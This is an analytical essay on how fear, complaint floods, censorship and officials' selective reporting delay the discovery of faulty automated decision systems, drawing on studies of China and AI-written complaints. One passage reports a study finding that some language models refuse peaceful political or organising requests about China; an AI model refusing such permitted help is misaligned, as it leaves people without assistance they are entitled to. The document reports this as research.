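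Over T months the excess grows to sT, while the standard deviation of the background grows only to √(BT). The alarm is due when

sT = 5√(BT), so T = 25B / s².

Now suppose that people become afraid to complain. The last column of the table counts 2,000 wrong decisions a month.

| Situation | s | B | Months to the alarm | People wronged by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 100 | 400 | 25 × 400 / 100² = 1 | 2,000 |
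| Fear stops 80% of all complaints | 20 | 80 | 25 × 80 / 20² = 5 | 10,000 |
| Fear stops 80% of genuine complaints only | 20 | 400 | 25 × 400 / 20² = 25 | 50,000 |

If fear reduces all complaints to a fraction f, the delay grows by a factor of 1/f, because the background complaints that hide the signal also decrease. If fear reduces only the genuine complaints to that fraction, the delay grows by a factor of 1/f². This worse case is quite plausible, because people may still ask freely about a late payment but be afraid to accuse the agency of taking money it had no right to.

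The calculation assumes an exactly known, constant background rate, a fault that starts suddenly and stays constant, a count that starts in the month the fault begins, and complainants who act independently. The formula gives the time at which the *expected* excess reaches the threshold, so chance could bring the alarm somewhat earlier or later. Even small errors in these assumptions would matter in the 25-month case, because the fault raises complaints only from 400 to 420 a month and a 5% seasonal change could hide it permanently. An analyst can detect the fault much sooner by reading the complaints as well as counting them. If reading rules out 90% of the background, B falls to 40 and the wait falls from 25 months to two and a half.

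### When one group is more afraid than others

With unequal fear, waiting may not help at all. Suppose a system harms one group at twice the average rate, and that group sends half as many reports per harm as the population does. Then

μ / μ₀ = RR × k = 2 × ½ = 1.

The group's share of reports equals its share of the population, so there is no reason for a test with β above 1 to flag it.

Suppose the frightened group makes up 20,000 of the 100,000 people who get a decision each month. The system wrongs 4% of them, or 800 people, and 2.5% of those complain, which gives 20 complaints. The other 80,000 people suffer 1,200 wrong decisions and send 80 complaints. The frightened group makes up 20% of the population and sends 20% of the genuine complaints, so the complaints show no disparity. More months of data would only make the 20% figure more precise. The agency would still get 100 genuine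 complaints a month, so it would notice that something was wrong, but it would not learn who was suffering most.

If the group stopped complaining altogether, everyone else would send 100% of the reports while making up 80% of the population, a ratio of 1.25. A test with β = 1.2 would eventually flag the majority, although the system harms them less than average. The bound is still β/b, but b would now have to be at least 1.67, and an administrator who didn't know about the silence would have no reason to choose so high a figure. To discover the frightened group, the agency would have to check a random sample of its own decisions, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak.

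### False alarms and organised campaigns

A threshold of five standard deviations is strict. At three, the alarm in the illustration would come after about eleven days if fear kept no one from complaining, and after nine months instead of 25 in the worst case. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, and investigating them takes staff away from real ones. An agency that checked 1,000 systems every month would get one or two false alarms a month at three standard deviations, and about one a century at five.

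These figures account only for chance, not for complaints that are untrue or coordinated. In the illustration, 100 people who agreed to complain in the same month would trigger the alarm even if the system worked perfectly. Dai and colleagues say their test controls errors about who is over-represented among the reports but cannot guarantee that the reports reflect real harm. Their paper on aggregated reporting mentions review bombing, in which a crowd posts hostile reviews together, as a related danger. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe how activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records after the 2020 US election. Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

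But victims organise too, and an agency that ignored every coordinated complaint would ignore people who had compared their cases. It would do better to check a random sample of the files behind the complaints. If it samples 20 files from a sudden wave of complaints and every decision is sound, the wave is probably a campaign or a misunderstanding. If 15 of the 20 files contain the same wrong sum, the agency has found a real error, regardless of who encouraged the complainants to write.

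### Complaints written by machines

Chatbots have made it much easier to complain. A person who suspects that her debt letter is wrong, but cannot say why in official language, can photograph the letter and have a chatbot draft a reply within a minute. This ought to increase the reporting rate, especially among people who find forms difficult.

Complaints have increased. Britain's Housing Ombudsman received 2,600 in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the CFPB rose fivefold over the same period, according to an article on a Ukrainian technology site (Сизов, 2026, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*). Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman rose by more than half between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026 (Loc, 2026, *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*). AI was one of several causes, along with housing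 reform and tenants' better knowledge of their rights. A Welsh council's annual report noted an increase in social-services complaints that had probably been written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

The complaints are also getting longer. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report, an association of British local-government lawyers said that most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and that the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. A caseworker for a British MP estimated that AI was involved in half the emails her office received. Not every public body has seen a large increase. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, but that was only 5% above the previous peak.

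The widest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). It defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains a public service. Among 2,288 services in twelve countries, the survey found 84 probable cases, spread across eleven of the countries. Ten of the cases concerned complaints and reports to regulators. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both had happened. Some submissions to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. Most users seemed to be acting in good faith, though a few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States.

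Schmitz and colleagues included only cases in which officials or another reputable source had blamed AI, so their survey cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. Some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate.

### Does a flood hide a fault?

Machine-written complaints can raise both the background and the number of genuine complaints about a fault, and the formula from the illustration, T = 25B/s², helps to separate these effects. Suppose the background rises fivefold, to 2,000 a month, while genuine complaints stay at 100. The alarm then takes five months instead of one, as long as it does when fear silences 80% of all complainants. But if genuine complaints also rise fivefold, to 500, the alarm takes only a fifth of a month, or about six days. When the background rises fivefold, genuine complaints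 need to rise by a factor of √5, about 2.2, for the agency to notice the fault as quickly as before.

Some evidence suggests that many of the new complaints are genuine. Сизов reports that some come from legitimate applicants, who use AI to submit claims that officials would otherwise have rejected. Cases at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, which the courts attribute largely to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. If their chances stayed the same, 55% more cases would mean 55% more successful ones, and in each of those a court would have corrected a wrong decision.

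All this assumes that someone can read the complaints. If an office can read only a random tenth of what it receives, the effect is the same as silencing 90% of complainants, and the alarm takes ten times as long to go off. Complaints are also harder to read than they were. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes complaints that cite invented or irrelevant sources. Britain's information regulator said that AI-written requests are often so long and repetitive that staff struggle to find what the person wants, according to 凤凰网. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that institutions used to treat a long, well-argued submission as a sign of effort, which it no longer is. Officials have therefore lost a rough guide to how much a complaint matters to its sender.

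### Remedies and whom they silence

The quickest remedies make complaining harder again. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation on energy. Schmitz and colleagues found such measures in 14 of their 84 cases and expect them to work. But a fee that deters 80% of complainants in every group delays the discovery of faults as much as fear that deters the same share. The fee probably won't deter every group equally, because people with little money or computer skill will give up first. A group that a benefits formula harms badly could then file only an ordinary share of the complaints, as in the example of unequal fear.

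A limit on how many complaints each person may send is less harmful, because a victim usually needs only one. To enforce it, the office has to check identities, which is awkward where people are afraid of the agency they are complaining about. The limit also doesn't restrict the length of each complaint. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*), while some British bodies have set word limits or introduced fixed forms. Forms make complaints easy to count and compare, but a form without a free-text box will miss any fault its designers didn't think of.

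For policy consultations, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest platforms where people vote on short statements, and panels of randomly chosen citizens. Both are harder to flood than an open inbox, if the organisers can verify that participants are real people. They are less suited to finding a faulty formula, because a random panel may include nobody the formula has harmed.

Offices can also use AI to read AI-written submissions. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments had introduced AI tools in response to the flood, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments or detecting fake medical certificates. Wiltshire Council in England is considering software that would summarise long emails and draft first replies. Unlike the other remedies, such software could restore an office's ability to read everything. But if it discards complaints in clumsy English more often than others, it silences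 one group even though nobody decided to do so. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a filter rejects real people if it is too strict and lets the flood through if it is too lax. An office can measure how often it wrongly rejects people by having staff read a random sample of the rejected complaints and record who sent them.

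## What censorship removes and what it lets through

Censorship also filters complaints, and how much it hinders error correction depends on which complaints it removes. If censors deleted a random tenth of the posts about a faulty debt formula, anyone counting the posts would discover the fault slightly later. But the fault might never come to light if they deleted only the posts in which victims compared their letters, even though almost every complaint would stay online.

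### Why a ruler might want critical newspapers

*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models the press as a way for a dictator to supervise the officials who carry out his policies. He wants them to work hard but cannot see whether they do. If newspapers are free to report how policies turn out, he can reward success and punish failure, and the government works better. But citizens read the same newspapers, and bad news may persuade them to overthrow him. He could use secret police to watch the officials without informing the public, but then he would have to trust the police.

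A much simplified version shows the trade-off. Let R be the dictator's income from oil, T his tax revenue when officials work hard, and t his revenue when they don't. Free media make officials work hard but add δ to the probability that he loses everything. He gains from free media if

(1 − δ)(R + T) > R + t, which is the same as T − t > δ(R + T).

With T = 100, t = 70 and δ = 0.1, the ruler benefits from free media only if R is below 200. Oil revenue doesn't depend on how hard officials work, so it increases what he could lose without increasing what free newspapers could earn him.

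The model therefore predicts freer media where there is less oil. Egorov and colleagues tested this with data from many countries over several years. Media were less free in oil-rich economies, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries, and the effect was especially strong in non-democracies. This fits the model, but it could also be because rulers with oil money can afford more police and more friendly newspapers. The pattern also doesn't prove that rulers with freer media acted on what they read.

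The dictator puts up with bad news about officials because their laziness costs him money. This suggests he would have little reason to protect journalists who expose an automated system that brings money in, such as a formula that generates false debt notices.

### How much bad news a ruler can afford

In that model the media are either free or not. Lorentzen (2009), in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, lets the ruler choose how much critical reporting to allow. The players are a central government, a large number of local officials, and a community under each official. The game runs as follows:

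1. The government sets a cap on negative reports and a punishment for any official whose community is the subject of one.
2. Each official who gets a chance to be corrupt decides whether to take it.
3. Each community does well or badly. It is more likely to do badly if its official is corrupt or if the country as a whole is in trouble.
4. Journalists report on the communities that are doing badly until they reach the cap, when the censors stop them.
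5. The government punishes the officials in the reports, and each community decides whether to revolt.

Let d be the share of communities doing badly and c the cap on the share that newspapers can report as doing badly. If d is below c, the newspapers report every case and everyone knows how bad things are. If d is above c, each case has only a c/d chance of being reported.

The cap exists because a revolt needs numbers. Suppose that its chance of success equals the share of communities that join, and that an unhappy community joins if it puts that chance above 70%. Suppose also that, before any news comes out, every value of d is equally likely. If people knew d exactly, they would revolt whenever it passed 70%, but the cap has to be much lower than that. When the reports stop at c, people can infer that the true figure is at least c. An unhappy community also takes its own troubles as a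 sign that things are bad elsewhere, so its average estimate of d is

(2/3) × (1 − c³) / (1 − c²).

This equals 0.7 when c = 0.25, so the government can allow reports on at most a quarter of all communities without risking a revolt.

With this cap, if 20% of communities are doing badly, the newspapers report all of them. If 50% are, they report half of those, and if 80% are, fewer than a third. Lorentzen assumes that the government doesn't learn about the unreported communities either, so it doesn't know how much discontent there is and can't identify all the officials responsible.

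Censorship also makes officials harder to control. Let g be what an official gains from corruption, φ the chance that a corrupt official ends up in the news, and τ the fraction by which honesty reduces that chance. The smallest punishment that deters corruption is

p = g / (φτ).

If censorship halves φ, the punishment has to double. Some of that punishment falls on honest officials, because their communities can do badly for other reasons.

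In the published version, *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), the government allows less reporting as social tension rises. Both versions predict that a smaller share of local failures will become public in bad times than in good ones.

The 2009 draft takes its evidence from Chinese journalism. In 1994 state television started a prime-time programme, *Focus*, that included investigations of official corruption. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* reported that unsafe blood collection had infected entire villages in Henan province with HIV, often with the collusion of local officials. In 2007 a television journalist exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province where as many as a thousand people, including children, worked in effect as slaves. Journalists understood that they could pursue low-ranking officials and solvable problems. The propaganda authorities told editors not to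 print too much bad news in a short time, and they often stopped coverage of a subject after a while, as they did with the kilns, the SARS epidemic and the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. These cases are consistent with the model, but Lorentzen chose them to illustrate it, and they don't show that the authorities allowed less reporting because discontent had grown.

An editor told Lorentzen that the authorities close a subject so soon because the longer reporters stay with an incident, the more they turn from bare facts to underlying causes. With a faulty algorithm, closing the subject early would cut off the most useful coverage. Reporters would start by describing people with impossible bills, and would need more time to work out that a single formula had produced them all.

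Lorentzen's cap also works only if journalists stick to local problems, such as a corrupt county chief. A formula used in every province also produces local stories, but together those stories amount to criticism of the central government.

### What Chinese censors delete

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from an online game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. The censors removed about 13% of them.

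King and colleagues then found 87 surges in discussion and identified the event behind each. They classed an event as having *collective action potential* if it involved a protest or organised crowd offline, people who had organised either before, or the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests. During surges about these events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. The share was 1 point lower than usual during surges about government policy and 4 points lower during surges about other news.

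Attacking or supporting the government had no measurable effect on whether censors removed a post. They removed about 80% of both kinds of post on three collective-action events, and about 10% of both kinds on three policy topics. For example, they left up a post that accused the city government of Yulin of being "shameless with greed", but removed one that praised the government's record on housing demolition and condemned a man who had set off bombs in Fuzhou.

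One of the most heavily censored events involved the sort of harm that complaints should reveal. People in Jiangsu province wrote that pollution from a company's battery factories had poisoned children with lead, and that hospitals were refusing to give patients their test results. In January 2011 villagers gathered at the factory to demand answers. The censors removed posts about the villagers' anger even though it was aimed mainly at a company.

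This study covered only posts that had appeared online, so it missed posts that software had blocked beforehand and people who had kept quiet out of fear. To deal with the first problem, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. Between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 individually written posts to 100 Chinese sites, assigning the subjects to accounts at random. Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to block or delete a post if it concerned a current collective-action event. Criticism again made no clear difference. Critical posts were censored more in six of the twelve topics and less in the other six, and nearly all the estimated differences were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

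The experiment also found a deployed automated system that worked badly. On 66 of the 100 sites, software held some posts for review, apparently because they contained certain keywords. It held 40% of all the posts submitted, and 63% of those never appeared, so this stage blocked about a quarter of the researchers' posts. They wrote about current affairs, so the figure for everyday chat was probably lower. The software did little to pick out posts about collective action, and if anything it held back slightly more posts that supported the government. Users could hardly get this fixed by complaining in public, because in the 2013 study, pornography and criticism of the censors were the only two subjects that censors removed at a high rate all the time.

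### Is criticism of the state safe?

King and colleagues concluded that Chinese censorship aimed to prevent collective action and did not aim to suppress criticism. Several researchers have disputed the claim about criticism.

*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 result after accounting for consultations, in which the government asks the public to comment on a policy. What happens to criticism that officials have invited is a poor guide to what happens to uninvited criticism.

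Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, accepts that the evidence for the collective-action theory is strong, but points out that censors remove some posts with no link to any protest and leave up others with an obvious link. Shao argues that censors distinguish criticism of the government's performance from challenges to the Communist Party's leading role, and ask whether a post could amount to an attack on one-party rule. A study that put both kinds of criticism into a single category could easily miss this distinction. If censors do draw this line, they don't always enforce it. King and colleagues quote a post that stayed online even though it called the Party's talk of internal democracy an excuse for one-party rule.

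It is also unclear whether the surviving posts show what the state tolerates or what companies tolerate. Private companies do much of the censoring, and Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, attributes most of the gaps in censorship to their interests, which differ from the state's. A social media company needs users, who want something to read. The experiment fits this in one respect, since privately owned sites held back fewer posts before publication than government sites did. Companies also have to guess what the state wants. A former employee of Sina, which runs the microblogging site Weibo, told the Committee to Protect Journalists for *The business of censorship* (2016) that some of the orders were very vague.

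The experiment leaves little doubt that in 2013 a link to a real protest greatly increased the risk of deletion. Criticism without such a link often survived, but its safety probably depended on its target and on the website. Both King studies are more than a decade old, and some subjects have since become riskier. According to *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China*, reporters once had some freedom to cover the economy, but the authorities have since restricted such reporting and arrested people for publishing bad economic news.

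### Fear, friction and flooding

Deletion is only one way to stop a complaint from spreading. Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the deletion studies, later divided censorship into three mechanisms, which Karpa and colleagues summarise. *Fear* deters people from sharing or seeking information by threatening to punish them. *Friction* makes information slower or more expensive to reach. *Flooding* buries it under other material.

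Fear can backfire if it is too visible. Saudi activists whom the state had imprisoned or tortured criticised it less after their release, but their arrests prompted more internet searches for their names and more anti-government feeling among their followers. Friction, such as blocking websites, manipulating search results or moving a newspaper article, is harder to notice. Widmer (2023) studied over a million articles on the websites of 53 Chinese news outlets from 2020 to 2022. An article that cited the state news agency, Xinhua, was about eight percentage points more likely to appear on the front page. A critical article left off the front page is still available, but fewer people will come across it. Friction can backfire too. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, users installed software to get around the block and found other forbidden material with it.

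The authorities have also increasingly shaped reports instead of banning them. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, found this shift over the years in 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities.

These methods hide different things from different people. In the earlier illustration, the wait for an alarm was T = 25B/s², where s is the number of genuine complaints a month and B is the number of other complaints. Fear reduces s for everyone, including the government, because people who are afraid don't complain. Flooding increases B for the public, but officials can leave out the accounts they know are their own. Friction reduces the number of complaints that ordinary readers find, but the state can still see most of them.

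When an editor drops an investigation out of fear, nobody learns what it would have found, which supports Lorentzen's assumption that governments lose information by censoring. Deleting a post is different, because someone may read the complaint before removing it. In most cases on Weibo, according to the former employee, software flagged a post and a member of staff at the company then decided what to do with it. But an employee whose job is to remove posts has no reason to find out whether they are true.

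### What officials could learn from social media

Chinese censors left a great deal of information on social media. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions that discussed protests and even more that accused people of corruption. The posts helped predict specific protests and which individuals would later face corruption charges. They also estimated that 600,000 accounts had links to the government and wrote 4% of all posts about politics and economics. They conclude that the government weighs the threat from social media against the value of the information citizens post there.

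These posts could have helped the authorities, but the predictions don't prove that anyone used them. Investigators might have charged the same people anyway, based on evidence from inside the Party or from private channels such as hotlines.

Corruption is also easier to spot this way than a faulty algorithm, because people accuse a named official. An analyst looking for corrupt officials will group complaints by official, which would scatter complaints about a national benefits formula over hundreds of local offices, each with only a few more than usual. To find the fault, the analyst would have to group complaints by the decision people were angry about, and would need a reason to think of doing so.

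### Predictions for harms from AI

None of these studies covered complaints about deployed AI systems, so the predictions below are inferences from them. They apply to a country that censors roughly as China did in the 2010s.

Complaints about a private firm's algorithm should survive more often than complaints about a state system, because they challenge the government less directly and a regulator can take credit for solving the problem. Chinese media, for example, exposed how delivery companies' algorithms put pressure on riders. Complaints about powerful firms should survive less often. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* describes how state-owned enterprises and large private companies press the state to censor negative reports, or pay media companies to drop them. A social media company can also delete complaints about its own algorithm itself. A complaint about a small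 lender's credit model may therefore be more likely to survive than one about a giant platform's algorithm, although the platform affects far more people.

Individual stories should survive censorship more often than organised campaigns, which matters because a faulty formula usually becomes apparent only when people combine their cases. Suppose victims publish 100 posts a month about a false debt, among 400 posts about other things, and an outside analyst counts them. If censors remove 10% of everything, 90 debt posts (s) and 360 others (B) remain, and the alarm takes about five weeks. If the victims then gather outside the debt office and censors start to remove 80% of the posts about the debt, s falls to 20 and the alarm takes nearly two years, though the protest itself might attract attention sooner. Victims who only compared letters online would probably do better, because King and colleagues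 found in 2014 that censors left alone posts about collective action that took place only online.

Chatbots may reproduce this pattern when people ask for help with a complaint. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten language models. Those from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. They also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. So a Chinese chatbot might help a woman dispute her own bill but refuse to help her organise her neighbours. It might also refuse to help with the bill if her letter criticised the government, because the models refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising.

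Lorentzen's model also implies that censors will let through a smaller share of bad news during a crisis, such as a recession or an epidemic. In a crisis, a government may also rush an automated system into use to ration aid, and more people will depend on it than in normal times. Officials who fear unrest have more reason to inspect the system themselves, which may partly make up for the lost reports. The model doesn't include this effect because it covers only failures that routine monitoring has missed.

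Researchers could test the first two predictions by adapting the 2014 experiment. They could submit matching posts about a billing error, some blaming a company's algorithm and others a ministry's, and compare how many of each were censored. To test the second prediction, they would need to write about real gatherings of victims, because a post about an invented protest could bring police to someone's home.

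## Private complaint channels and the effect of making complaints public

A government can censor what citizens tell one another and still let them complain to it privately. It could delete every post about a faulty debt formula, for example, and still learn about the fault through letters, phone calls and officials' reports. Many authoritarian states invite complaints for this reason.

### The case for doing without open dissent

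Dimitrov (2023), in *Dictatorship and Information*, compares how communist governments in Europe and China have found out about discontent. They can assess it after people have shown it openly, for example by counting strikes, or they can try to anticipate it. A letter about an unheated flat helps them anticipate it because it arrives before anyone protests in the streets and it specifies the building and the fault. According to the New Books Network page about the book, the dictator's dilemma had led scholars to expect autocracies to be short-lived. Dimitrov argues that some of them have found ways to reduce the dilemma.

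Private complaints have advantages for a ruler. They can contain as much detail as a public post without showing other citizens how many people are angry. Writing one takes less courage than protesting, since the writer is asking for help rather than opposing anyone. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, add that secret police and oversight committees have reasons to collude with the officials they are supposed to watch, while ordinary citizens have few such reasons.

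China has built complaint channels on a large scale. People can take a petition to a Bureau of Letters and Visits, call a hotline, write to a mayor's online mailbox or post on a government forum. Journalists at the state news agency also write confidential bulletins for leaders about matters that newspapers may not print. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that the environment ministry's hotline and website, known as 12369, received 1,860,149 complaints between 2017 and 2019. Each complaint goes to the local environmental agency, which has a legal duty to investigate, and every level of government can see it. If all complaints went only to officials, rulers would get much of the information that a free press provides without citizens seeing any of it.

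### Which complaints get an answer

In a 2013 survey of 29 Chinese provincial capitals, about 10% of respondents had made a complaint or suggestion to their local government, and 55% of those said the government had helped with their problem. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) reports these figures and describes an experiment to find out what makes officials reply.

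Researchers posted a request for help on the official web forums of 2,103 of China's 2,869 counties. The fictional writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his ill mother and a son at school. He said his neighbourhood committee had told him that he wasn't eligible for Dibao, a cash benefit for people on very low incomes. About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this letter, and the rest received it with one of three additions. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

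| Addition to the letter | Counties that replied | Counties whose reply anyone could read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 21% |
| Others nearby had the same problem, and they might do something about it together | 10 points more | 10 points more |
| He would report the matter to higher officials | 8 points more | 5 points more (could be chance) |
| He was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party | 4 points more (could be chance) | 4 points more (could be chance) |

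The results partly support the case for private channels. A third of counties answered a stranger who had no influence and made no threat, and a faulty formula could easily cause the problem he described, a refused benefit. But two-thirds did not reply, and officials were more helpful when he added a threat. Chen and colleagues treat the first addition as a threat of collective action. It also told officials that the problem affected other people, which may have been reason enough to reply, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

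Replying to a complaint is also much less than correcting the problem. The researchers measured whether officials provided information, which takes a few minutes. They could not measure whether officials would reverse the decision, because the family was fictional. The forums were less public than they looked, since fewer than 5% displayed a new post immediately and the rest held it until someone in the government had reviewed it.

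### What officials leave out of their reports

The threat to tell higher officials had some force because those officials might not otherwise have found out. China has five levels of government, and a complaint usually climbs them one at a time. At each level, the leaders decide who gets promoted in their own departments, so a department that collects complaints is reporting on the people who control its staff's careers.

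Pan and Chen compared the complaints one such department collected with those it passed on, using emails leaked in December 2014. The emails came from the propaganda department of a prefecture (the level between a province and its counties) in south central China. The department monitored online complaints and summarised those that were causing anger. Some of its reports went to the province and others stayed within the prefecture. Together, the reports from January to November 2014 contained 1,412 different complaints, of which the department sent 590, or 42%, to the province. The figures for complaints of wrongdoing were as follows:

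| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| A county where at least two prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 (38%) |
| Any other county | 136 | 68 (50%) |

The pattern remained when Pan and Chen accounted for other explanations, such as the tone of a complaint or whether the matter was the province's responsibility. A complaint was 21 percentage points less likely to be reported to higher officials if it accused the prefecture.

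One of the complaints that stayed in the prefecture resembles those about the Australian debt letters. People in one county wrote that the health insurance bureau had forced them to pay for two extra years, more than 2,700 yuan in total. The bureau gave no receipts, and the money never appeared in their health accounts.

Complaints about problems shared by several households were 46 points less likely to reach the province than complaints from a single household. About 95% of complaints concerned shared problems, so this comparison rests on only about 70 individual ones. If the pattern holds more widely, it makes faulty formulas harder to detect, because the complaints that best reveal them are those in which people say their neighbours have the same problem.

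The department hardly needed censorship to keep the province from learning about the complaints. About 84% of them were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, and most were still online when Pan and Chen searched for them. They conclude that the province wasn't searching. Leaving things out is also safer than lying, since the reports that the province received were incomplete but contained nothing false.

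These emails come from a single prefecture, and they don't record what officials said by phone or in person. The prefecture's leaders had more to gain from promotion than their provincial superiors did, which gave them a strong motive to hide things. But Pan and Chen found the same career structure in 45 of 54 randomly chosen prefectures. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that local newspapers similarly underreport corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, although readers are more interested in those scandals. The underreporting was greater when the official was well connected.

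The earlier illustration suggests how much delay this can cause. An analyst who saw 100 genuine complaints a month about a fault, among 400 others, would detect it in one month. Suppose the analyst works for the province, and the prefecture passes on only 22% of the complaints about the fault, because they accuse it of wrongdoing, and 43% of the rest, as this one did. The province then receives 22 genuine complaints and 172 others a month, and the wait becomes 25 × 172 / 22², or about nine months. Nobody has been silenced, and the prefecture, which received them all, could have detected the fault in the first month.

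### When officials supply the figures

Officials can also falsify numbers. Local environmental bureaus in China used to measure air pollution and send the results to the central government, which did not validate them. Low readings helped local officials meet their targets, and polluting factories helped the local economy. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitors to a network that sends readings to the ministry and the public in real time.

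Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, from 654 stations just before and after their city made the change. Reported levels jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of about 100, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump, and the instruments for measuring PM10 hadn't changed, so the air was no dirtier than before and the earlier reports had been about a third too low.

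An earlier version of the study, by Greenstone and colleagues, found that 33 of 74 cities had clearly underreported pollution, and that underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted places. One way to underreport was to leave out the worst hours, since the old rules accepted a daily average based on only 12 hours of readings. The new rules require 20. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the change, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves, though the government was also telling people more about pollution at the time.

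Automatic monitoring is a good substitute for complaint where instruments can measure the harm, but in this case public criticism came before the monitoring. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter. The readings were usually higher than the official figures, and people began to doubt the government. Greenstone and colleagues describe the government's new standards and monitoring network as an attempt to win back public trust.

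A model by Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, shows what false figures do to a ruler who relies on them. Let v be the true gap between results and the ruler's plan, and let e be the part of it that advisers conceal. The ruler sees only v − e and corrects that at a rate α. Leaving out random shocks,

dv/dt = −α(v − e).

Suppose a harvest is 20 million tonnes short (v = −20) and advisers conceal 15 million tonnes of the shortfall (e = −15). The ruler sees a shortfall of 5 million tonnes and acts to close it. The correction stops when v equals e, because the ruler then sees no shortfall, but the country is still 15 million tonnes short.

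In the full model, the advisers' deception grows whenever there is trouble and never shrinks, because an adviser who turned honest would have to explain why the figures had suddenly got worse. The ruler keeps control for some months, at most a year, and then gradually loses it while believing things are going fairly well. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but a single series of figures is a weak test. The Chinese monitors are also an exception to the assumption that deception never shrinks, since they removed much of it almost overnight.

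### Public and private appeals against polluters

Officials may not act even when they have accurate figures. China's environment ministry monitors the emissions of 24,620 industrial plants, which produce more than 75% of the country's industrial air and water pollution. The readings go to regulators and onto public websites every hour, and the ministry takes many precautions against tampering. Yet more than 33% of the plants broke their emission limits at some point in 2019.

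Local regulators explained to Buntaine and colleagues that politicians who could influence regulators' careers unofficially told them not to harm production or jobs, which meant going easy on important firms. But a protest could also end a career, so regulators had good reason to overlook a violation until it made people angry.

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints could change this. They randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups and checked daily, from 6 May to 31 December 2020, which plants had exceeded their limits. Graduate students, who didn't know which group a plant was in, removed false readings, such as those from a plant that had stopped production. Volunteers from environmental organisations then complained about the remaining violations.

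- For a seventh of the plants, they did nothing.
- For five-sevenths, they complained privately: to the local regulator by direct message, on the 12369 website or through the hotline, or by phone to the firm itself.
- For the last seventh, they wrote a public post on the social media site Weibo and tagged the regulator's official account.

Public and private complaints used essentially the same wording. Volunteers made 2,941 complaints, at most one a week about the same plant. The table compares each group with the plants that the volunteers did not complain about.

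| | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a plant broke its limits | 24% fewer | 62% fewer |
| Concentration of sulphur dioxide in its emissions | Little change (could be chance) | 12.2% lower |
| Concentration of organic pollution in its waste water | Little change (could be chance) | 3.7% lower |

Private complaints were far from useless, since they prevented about a quarter of violations. But the method of complaining privately made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the firm as well as the regulator. Nor could numbers make up for the lack of publicity. When several people complained privately about the same violation, the plant improved no more than if one person had. (That comparison was not part of the random assignment, so it is weaker evidence.)

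A second experiment within the first tested the effect of publicity more directly. The researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. The other posts received fewer than one on average. The extra attention raised the share of posts that got a reply from the regulator by about 40%, from a base of 15.5%, and doubled the average length of replies. It also raised the chance of an inspection of the plant by nearly 65%. Ten likes is a small number, though it is three or four times what such posts usually receive.

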